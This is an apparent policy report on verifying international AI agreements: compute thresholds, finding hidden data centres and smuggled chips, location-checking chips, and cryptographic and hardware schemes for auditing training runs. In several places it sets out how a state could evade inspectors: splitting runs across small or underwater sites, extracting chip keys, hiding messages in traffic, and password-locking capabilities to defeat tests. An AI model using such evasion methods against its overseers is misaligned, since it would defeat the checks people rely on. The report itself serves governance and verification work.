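Companies made their commitments to the Biden White House as a stopgap until regulations on the same issues came into force. Biden's executive order of October 2023 provided some of that regulation by requiring companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term (CGTN, 2026). The voluntary commitments outlasted the order, which was meant to strengthen them. A president can revoke an executive order at will, whereas California's legislature would have to vote to repeal its law.

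The new accord may or may not become law. The signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and some industry leaders have asked the US government for rules, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

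## What kinds of AI agreement could be verified?

Before turning any of these voluntary norms into a treaty, a government would have to ask whether rivals could check compliance. States need to know far less about each other's affairs to verify an agreement to share research than to verify a limit on what their data centres compute. Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and judge how well states could verify an example of each, today and after five years of serious effort. They split regulation into two cases because the two differ so much in how well states could verify them. The judgements date from July 2025 and are based on existing research and conversations with specialists, not on trials.

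| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources | Joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
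| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Rules on what AI chips compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

### Why the verdicts differ

States have long experience of transferring sensitive knowledge and equipment, such as in civilian nuclear energy. A state that receives AI research can repeat an experiment or compare the findings with what its own intelligence services know, but it will struggle to find out whether the sender held something back. Offers of help can also arouse suspicion. When the United States considered helping Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal, the Pakistani government worried that the technology might let Washington block the use of Pakistan's own weapons, and nobody found a way to resolve this doubt. A buyer of AI chips may fear tampering,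 while the seller may fear resale or military use. Better verification tools would reduce these fears only slightly, so five years of work on them does not change the assessment.

Pooling resources is easier to verify because a joint institution normally shows its members how it spends their contributions. The European Coal and Steel Community worked this way in industries central to its members' security. However, this advantage is limited to the joint project. If states agreed to build the riskiest AI only in one shared laboratory, they would also have to check that nobody was building it elsewhere, which is a form of regulation.

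Emergency agreements need wide access to other countries' computations to detect a dangerous system. A mechanism that could shut down such a system might also help an enemy in a war, so the verdict on whether these agreements could be verified after five years is only "maybe".

Rules on data centres cannot be verified today because AI chips are general-purpose, so what a data centre is computing cannot be inferred from its size. Harack and colleagues expect this to change because some chips already have features that could help prove what they ran without exposing the data. They estimate that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that a broader system would take one to three years of intense work. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the neutral data centre their scheme relies on can be built.

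*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that, of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, 15 already had a commercial basis, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. The "yes" in the table therefore depends on rivals jointly inspecting and monitoring the equipment.

### Four pessimistic assumptions

Harack and colleagues wanted proposals that would still work in bad conditions, so they made four assumptions, each of which makes the inspectors' job harder:

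- *Developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency.* Inspectors must then cover small data centres as well as large ones, and work out whether jobs at different sites belong to the same model.
- *Algorithms may improve quickly.* The same chips could then produce more dangerous models each year, so an agreement would have to keep revising its limits.
- *Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.* The computers that inspectors want to examine will therefore hold state secrets.
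- *Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.* Negotiators could not avoid the problem by exempting the military, as the UN Dialogue and the Council of Europe's convention do.

Splitting a training run across many sites does not necessarily hide it from inspectors, at least in data centres that a state has declared. Suppose a cheating developer splits one run into 1,000 jobs, and inspectors examine a random 1% of all jobs. The chance that they examine none of the illicit ones is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.004%. If they recognise only one in ten of the illicit jobs they examine, the developer's chance of escaping detection rises to about 37%. Random checks therefore work well only if inspectors have a good chance of recognising an illicit job from a single piece of the training run.

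These verification methods do not work on undeclared sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that governments register every cluster of chips above a set computing speed or memory size, since a network of small clusters could otherwise do the work of one large data centre.

### Secrets and missing evidence

An inspection has to reveal enough to show compliance, but what it reveals may also help an enemy. This is the transparency-security trade-off. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him. The trade-off is another reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, since effective inspections could have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

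The trade-off is worse when the information is more sensitive, when more of it has nothing to do with the agreement, and when the rival knows less already. An inspector can count chips and trace cables in a data centre without learning what the chips are calculating. Checking the calculations would reveal much more, unless a technical scheme could keep the data hidden. Even the location of chips can be sensitive, because a full list of the sites where an army keeps them would help an enemy choose targets.

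A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it would have to rule out every hidden team, site and model. Arms control agreements usually deal with this by requiring each side to declare what it has, and inspectors then look for gaps in the declarations. This is easier when the activity uses something finite, such as chips, because every chip inspectors account for is one fewer for secret work.

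Even a small gap in accounting for chips can matter. Suppose a state has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them. If each of the other 50,000 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they could perform 10^26 operations, enough for a very large training run, in about 58 days. If inspectors could account for 99%, the same run would take more than nine months, giving other governments more time to notice. Chips that the state had manufactured in secret would not appear in the total.

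### What would count as a high-risk system?

A treaty that restricts dangerous AI must define which systems it covers. Harack and colleagues propose the term "systemically risky AI" for systems with a credible chance of causing a war between great powers or a loss of human control. They exclude any system that the great powers are willing to let spread. This definition comes close to what governments fear most, but inspectors could not measure whether a system meets it. Negotiators would need more concrete criteria, such as the compute used to train a model, the abilities it shows in tests, or what people use it for.

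Existing laws mostly start with training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order, no longer in force, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. California's law also uses 10^26 and counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). None of these thresholds includes the compute used when people run the model.

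One advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins. A threshold also spares most of the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat compute as a second-best choice. Ideally, states might approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that a particular system is safe, but the science of AI safety is not yet mature enough for that.

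Measured capabilities are closer to the danger, but a test shows only the least a model can do, and a state could lock a dangerous ability behind a password that inspectors do not know. Tests on a finished model may also come too late. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, so a state might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy of a model that failed.

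Rules based on use can cover harms that have little to do with a model's size. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger might not be better* describes a system that needed little computing power but discriminated against minorities and low-income families, leading to unjust debt collection, family separations and suicides. A treaty on catastrophic risks could reasonably leave such cases to national law. Use is also the most intrusive thing to inspect, because a request to find a software flaw could come from a company's security team or from a criminal, and an inspector would need to see the context to tell which.

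California's law combines these approaches by using compute to decide which developers it covers and potential harm to define catastrophic risk. According to the National Law Review, the definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Better algorithms steadily weaken any fixed limit on compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today and a treaty bans training runs above 10^25. Developers could reach the capability without breaking the ban after about 25 months at the slowest of these rates, or about seven months at the fastest.

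A threshold can also become too low for its original purpose as ordinary developers start to use more compute. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. The European Commission had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but it had not committed to updating it. Inspectors using a threshold like this could spend their time on unremarkable models while a more efficient and more dangerous model stayed below it.

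Developers might use distillation to get around the limit. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* suggests that a developer could keep a large model in-house and sell only a distilled one below the EU's threshold, because the AI Act regulates only systems that companies place on the market. Ansari cites a different reading, in which the Act also covers models that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions. A treaty could address this by limiting large training runs whether or not anyone sells the resulting model. Developers could still distill existing large models, and Harack and colleagues think that tracking everything such models produce is probably infeasible.

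Heavy computation after training, such as generating many answers and picking the best, creates a further gap. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation to answer. Barnett replies that if dangerous results need that much computation, they may also need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. Monitoring large clusters works less well for a model that is dangerous without the extra computation, because a handful of chips can run a frontier model once a huge cluster has trained it. Barnett would therefore rather prevent the training of such models than control their use.

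Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that a number cannot do the whole job. They would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then test what those models can do and monitor them after release. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a broader measure:

score = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

The weights *a* and *b* reflect how much each kind of compute adds to performance. If they are equal, a model with a hundredth of another's training compute and a hundred times its inference compute gets the same score. Negotiators would have to agree on the weights and on how to treat a user who buys more chips and runs the model for longer after its release.

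Barnett would also restrict research that makes AI more capable for the same compute. Inspectors could interview leading researchers about their work, and because such researchers are relatively few, a secret programme might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. Such checks would lose much of their value if AI systems did the research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) offers some hope that a compute limit would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it, because researchers need chips to develop and test new algorithms.

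### AI-enabled weapons

Weapons are the hardest case because almost any detail of their design could help an enemy plan countermeasures. They also move around, and their owner can install new software as soon as the inspectors have left. Harack and colleagues consider four claims that a state might try to prove:

- *The AI cannot fire the weapon.* Inspectors would examine the hardware to confirm this, and would probably learn other secrets as they did so. The state could still let a remote computer give the order to fire, although an enemy might jam the signal.
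- *The weapon is too simple to act alone.* Its processor, memory or power supply might be too small for full autonomy. Proving this would again expose the design.
- *The weapon contains an approved model.* Inspectors would need a way to identify the installed model without being able to copy it, ideally even from wreckage. The necessary hardware does not yet exist, and frequent software updates would complicate the checks.
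- *Soldiers used the weapon lawfully.* The weapon could log its actions and produce cryptographic commitments that prevent anyone from altering the record unnoticed. The state could then reveal the log months or years later, perhaps after the war.

Logging needs the least new technology, but somebody must still decide whether an attack was lawful. Software cannot easily apply the laws of war, and human assessors would see details of military operations that the state wants to keep secret. Keeping the log secret for a long time would ease that worry, but other governments would then wait years to learn about a violation. For now, governments generally apply their own interpretation of the rules to their own weapons and show other countries very little of how they do it.

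## How could hidden AI chips and data centres be found?

A state that wanted to exceed a limit on training would probably do it at a site it had not declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcing such a limit into three tasks. Inspectors must supervise known chips, track new chips as factories produce them, and find any chips a state has already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips.

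### How big is a hidden training run?

Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. It uses Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that still serves as the standard unit for comparing AI hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing their peak speed by the H100's. In theory an H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, however, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations is more realistic. The run then takes

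10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. On 30,000 chips, that is roughly 96 days.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, while Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser's *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) puts the figure at about 150. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, midway between these estimates, a hidden site with 30,000 H100s would draw 42 megawatts. The chips would cost about $750 million at $25,000 each, the approximate price in two cases listed in Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026).

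With newer hardware, a hidden data centre would need fewer chips and less power. Epoch AI's conversions imply that one Nvidia B200 chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so 12,000 B200s would be enough for the same run. Performance per watt has been rising by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, chips three years newer than the H100 could complete the run in the same time on about 10 megawatts.

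### Looking for the building

Satellites are the obvious national technical means to start with. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better, but data centres' size and cooling needs also suggest that detection gets harder below about 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into roughly 2,000 square metres and usually needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small looks odd.

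An analyst should therefore be able to recognise the 42-megawatt site in the right picture, but finding that picture is harder. Epoch AI estimates that its map of large data centres covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the owners of these data centres were not trying to hide them. The hidden site is also smaller than 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI warns that many sites of that size may go unnoticed, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can refuse to let them into its airspace.

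Infrared cameras can detect the heat from chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers them particularly promising for finding concealed sites, and suggests that states promise not to interfere with each other's observation, as the United States and Russia did in their START nuclear treaties. A state might evade the cameras by building underground, and methods that detect underground construction may be unable to tell a data centre from any other tunnel.

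A site on the seabed would be even harder to see from above. Teague and colleagues found that satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water, and that underwater microphones would do only slightly better. But building it would be conspicuous. A capsule that Microsoft tested off Orkney drew 240 kilowatts, so the hidden run would need 175 of them. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their position. Repairs are the worst problem, because technicians cannot reach a sealed capsule. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

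Electricity use could also help investigators find hidden data centres. Offices use less power at night, while a data centre in the middle of a training run draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that only about 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, so investigators could look at each one. They would also have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, which have a similar pattern of use. American officials have identified 137 in the United States alone. This method depends on utilities handing over their records, and a government could avoid the grid by generating its own power. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than enough for a hidden site.

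All of these methods are less reliable when the owner is trying to defeat them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody had hidden them. But they could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 30,000-chip site.

### Thirty small sites

The government could also split the run across thirty sites with 1,000 chips each. The figures on data centres, cooling and satellite detection in this table come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

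| | One site of 30,000 chips | Thirty sites of 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 42 megawatts | 1.4 megawatts each, 42 in all |
| Data centres in the same class | 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts | Between 1,325 and 30,000 above 1 megawatt |
| Cooling | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels |
| Satellite test | Recognised every site of this size | Missed all four sites below 10 megawatts |
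| Data traffic | Mostly inside one building | Between thirty places for over three months |
| Chips to obtain | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Splitting the run makes each building look ordinary, but it does not reduce the total demand for chips and electricity and may increase it. If the slower links between sites reduced the chips' useful speed by a fifth, the run would take 120 days instead of 96.

Using thirty sites also gives investigators more chances to find one. If each site has an independent 5% chance of discovery during the run, the chance that at least one is found is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. At 1% per site, it is only 26%. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a good disguise would protect all the sites and a shared supplier could expose them all. Finding one site might be enough to expose the whole scheme if its lease or invoices led investigators to the others.

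Private companies would find it harder to split up a computing job unnoticed if they rented their chips. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect a customer who does this to avoid regulation. A state that runs its own sites has no cloud provider monitoring its use.

Some proposals would require inspectors to find much smaller sites than these. One draft agreement in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s would draw about 22 kilowatts. Even the equipment for 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container, and its air conditioning looks like the units on 43% of American commercial buildings. To enforce a rule this strict, inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants.

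### Insiders and inspectors

A secret data centre needs staff. Teague and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, the hidden run would have about 14 a day, and technicians would have to fix some of them by hand. Builders, electricians and researchers would also know something about the project.

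*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as highly feasible within a year, sooner than most technical methods. An American programme set up in 2010 for people who report securities fraud is a precedent for a whistleblower scheme. Such a scheme would be hard to apply to a secret state project, because employees who reported it might face prison or worse, so governments would need to offer informants and their families protection abroad. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power.

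A satellite image of an unusual cooling plant justifies a request to visit, and inspectors can then confirm or rule out the suspicion by counting any AI chips in the building. Inspections could start with today's technology if the state lets inspectors in. For declared sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using cameras to show that nobody removes chips, and checking for hidden rooms during construction. It also suggests looking for implausible uses, such as an AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations.

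Visits without continuous monitoring can miss a lot. A broker who called himself William arranged an order of AI chips large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists 2,400 chips under his name among its alleged smuggling cases.

### Following the chips from the factory

Because buildings are so hard to find, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips first and data centres second. Very few companies can make leading AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make fast memory to the standard these processors require. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these firms could record every chip as it leaves the production line.

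A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would report every sale or move. States would declare the chips they already had when they joined. Inspectors could compare the declarations with chipmakers' sales records and with what they found in data centres.

Outsiders can already compile part of such a registry. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue and prices to estimate how many chips it has sold, and has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is still far more than the 30,000 needed for the hidden run. Knowing who owns the chips also does not show where they are.

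Payments and customs records can expose chips diverted from official sales channels. The $750 million for the hidden run would have to pass through banks, probably by way of shell companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. A government hiding chips could also falsify its figures.

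### How many chips have gone missing?

American export controls are the best available test of whether anyone can keep track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power, and enough for 22 simultaneous hidden runs like the one above.

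Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first adds up the chips involved in smuggling alleged in court cases and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Two cases make up most of the total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

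For the second method, Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. This gives a median of about 700,000, compared with about 530,000 from the first method.

The weakest number in the first method is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, drawing partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true total would be only a quarter larger than what investigators have found if the share were 80%, but ten times as large if it were 10%.

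Other estimates fall in the same range. The think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and ChinaTalk estimated about 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting dealers, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than if they were independent. CNAS also found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

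A treaty might do better than this record suggests, since both governments would have promised to stop the trade. Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers could advertise them and journalists could count the dealers. But a government building a secret data centre would not advertise, and would have far more money and legal cover than the brokers in Epoch AI's list.

### Chips that report where they are

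Chipmakers could also build a location check into the chip. Servers at known locations send the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the servers time the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

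The check fails if someone extracts the key, because another device in the permitted place could then answer on the chip's behalf. The *Summary* from MIRI, a research group that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI work, warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from current chips. A chip with no outside connection cannot answer at all, but inspectors would at least know which chip was missing and could ask its buyer about it, if a registry showed who that was.

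Some chips already undergo a commercial version of the check. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world's stock. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect some customers' sites after delivery but has not disclosed the penalties for failing to comply.

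The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track their chips. They could do so through site inspections, sworn statements from customers or signals from the chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that a Washington research centre found signals to be the cheapest option. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed it.

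The bill would reveal where chips are without giving anyone the power to switch them off, but a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Some Chinese firms rent computing power in foreign data centres, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, so every chip could be in its permitted country while a developer elsewhere trained a model on it. The United States would also be asking China to trust a tracking system run by an American company, whereas a treaty would need a system that both sides could examine.

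### Old chips, gaming cards and Chinese chips

Factory controls and built-in location checks are most useful for chips that have not been made yet. A state that expected an agreement could hide existing chips before it had to declare them. The most detailed public estimate of how many it could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A describes a joint US-Chinese system of AI control. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips by starting with the giant data centres and following customer records for the rest. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

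The discussion under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate in more detail. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median secret project would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for later detection, enough for 50 of the hidden runs described above. These figures assume that the United States carries out the group's policies competently, and the group says its members disagreed about them.

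Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% figure to China's chips alone, but the quoted range is a share of the world's chips. If China owned 15% of the world's AI computing power, which is the UN panel's estimate for the largest supercomputers, then hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding about 9% of China's own computing power.

Most proposals leave out consumer graphics cards, which people buy for games but can also use to train AI. MIRI's summary argues that most are too weak to need monitoring for now. If a card had a tenth of an H100's useful speed, the hidden run would take 300,000 of them, connected by much slower links. Better training methods could make monitoring necessary, so *Article VIII* of one draft treaty would restrict research on distributed training and on training with consumer hardware. That would slow the spread of such methods, but it would also mean policing ordinary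 computer science. Registering every gaming card instead would hardly be realistic.

A system based on Nvidia's sales records would not cover Chinese production. American officials estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Huawei's best chip is roughly comparable to the H100, so less than two months of that output would supply the hidden run. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity. The more likely risk is that a known factory under-reports its output. To detect this, inspectors would need to compare the factory's finished chips with its supplies of silicon wafers and memory, which would require access to Chinese plants as well as TSMC's. A shortage of fast memory currently limits Chinese output, but Chinese firms are trying to make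 more of their own, which would give inspectors more plants to visit.

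## How could computations be checked without exposing secrets?

Checking what a data centre's chips calculate, rather than just counting the chips, could expose trade or military secrets. Harack and colleagues propose that a computer neither side controls alone should examine the code, the training data and the finished model, and release only a verdict. Nobody has built the complete system, but researchers tested several parts of it in 2025 and 2026, mostly on small models.

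### The scheme, step by step

The scheme relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. The usual tool is a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. Changing one character of the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string. If the Prover hands over the string today and the file next year, the Verifier can hash the file and see whether it is the original. If the content is easy to guess, the Prover adds a long random number before hashing so that the Verifier cannot discover the content by trying every possibility.

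Suppose an agreement forbids training on a list of dangerous biological data, and the Prover is about to train a model in a declared data centre. The check would work like this:

1. *Inspection.* Both sides inspect the hardware and confirm that data can enter and leave only by known routes. Cameras and other sensors then watch for changes.
2. *Commitment.* During training, equipment in the data centre produces commitments to the code, the data, the model's weights and the outputs. The Verifier receives these strings but not the material itself.
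3. *Selection.* The Verifier chooses which material to examine, after the Prover has committed to it.
4. *Transfer.* The Prover sends the chosen material, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. Computers there hash it and compare the results with the earlier commitments, which exposes any alteration.
5. *Testing.* Programs search the training data for forbidden items and test the model. Both sides review the programs beforehand, but the Verifier can keep its test questions secret, just as the Prover keeps its data secret.
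6. *Verdict.* Both sides learn whether the material complied, and the neutral data centre deletes everything else.

In a stricter variant, the equipment locks the finished model with two keys, one from each side. The Prover cannot use the model until it passes the check, so the Prover has a strong reason to resolve any dispute quickly.

The scheme can only enforce rules that a computer can apply to digital material. It also cannot, by itself, verify work that uses outside tools such as the internet, because data could enter or leave undetected. This is a serious gap now that many models work as agents.

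### On the chip or on the cable

A commitment shows that the Prover has not altered a record, but not that the record is complete. The equipment that produces the commitments must therefore capture everything the chips do. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to achieve this.

The on-chip version uses confidential computing, a set of hardware features that let a machine run a program on data its operator cannot read. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of which code it has loaded, and the Verifier can check the signature from anywhere. Nvidia's H100 already has these features, and Nvidia advertises that its newer Blackwell chips can use them across large clusters at close to normal speed.

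The off-chip version records the traffic between machines without modifying the AI chips. Devices on the network cables hash passing data and send the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover stores the data itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes recording traffic between a chip and its memory as very difficult, since it runs to terabytes a second. Connections between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and have more open designs. Harack and colleagues would record traffic only where it enters or leaves a pod (a group of dozens to hundreds of chips) or the whole data centre.

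| | On-chip: confidential computing | Off-chip: recording network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The chip's design, its maker and its secret key | Simpler devices that both sides can inspect or build together |
| Cost | Little new hardware, some loss of speed | New devices, and storage for the recorded data |
| Speed of deployment | Available now on recent chips; new features would take years | Perhaps several months of focused work, but untested at scale |
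| Main weak points | Physical attacks by the owner; older chips lack the features | Unrecorded connections; messages hidden in permitted traffic |

The on-chip version is closer to being ready, but rival states would find it harder to trust. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it. American inspectors relying on Huawei's chips to verify a Chinese data centre's work would have to trust that Huawei had not helped its government to cheat. A Chinese operator of Nvidia chips would worry that the security features might leak its secrets. Recording devices do not need the most advanced chips, so the two governments could jointly supervise their production in an older factory.

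*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the most detailed design for such a device. The device sits between a data centre and the outside world and sends hashes to the Verifier along an optical fibre. A splitter, a passive piece of glass, diverts some of the light to the Prover, who can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Each side relies on its own processors and uses splitters to monitor the other's, so neither has to trust a shared chip.

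The device also removes places to hide a message. A sender could hide one in network packet fields whose values hardly matter or in the gaps between packets, so the device overwrites those fields and sends packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields need random values, and whoever chose them could hide a message there. To prevent this, each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them to produce the random value.

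Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have a design and a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers have built hardware that cleans traffic at that speed, so closing the gap looks like an engineering task. Whether a rival state's experts could find a way round the device is a harder question, and nobody has yet tried to do so.

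Harack and colleagues suggest running both versions at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat two independent systems. However, confidential computing may encrypt the traffic between chips, leaving the recording devices with unreadable data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the Prover could either disclose the encryption keys only to machines it oversees or leave confidential computing off during ordinary work.

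### Guarding the hardware against its owner

A state has unlimited access to its own data centres, so it is a far stronger attacker than an ordinary hacker. Nvidia does not intend the confidential computing on its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A state that extracted a chip's key could produce false statements about what the chip had run.

The proposed remedies mostly aim to make an attack detectable. Inspectors can monitor the machine room with cameras and send each chip frequent coded messages that only the genuine chip can answer. They can also seal the hardware so that opening it leaves a mark. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, argues that most physical attacks cause damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. Seals and cameras also need not reveal anything about the Prover's calculations.

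A more ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Engineers would place a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips, which would avoid the long wait for a new generation. However, the estimate is for a proposed design, and enclosures that resist a determined state are very difficult to make.

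### Where the secrets would meet

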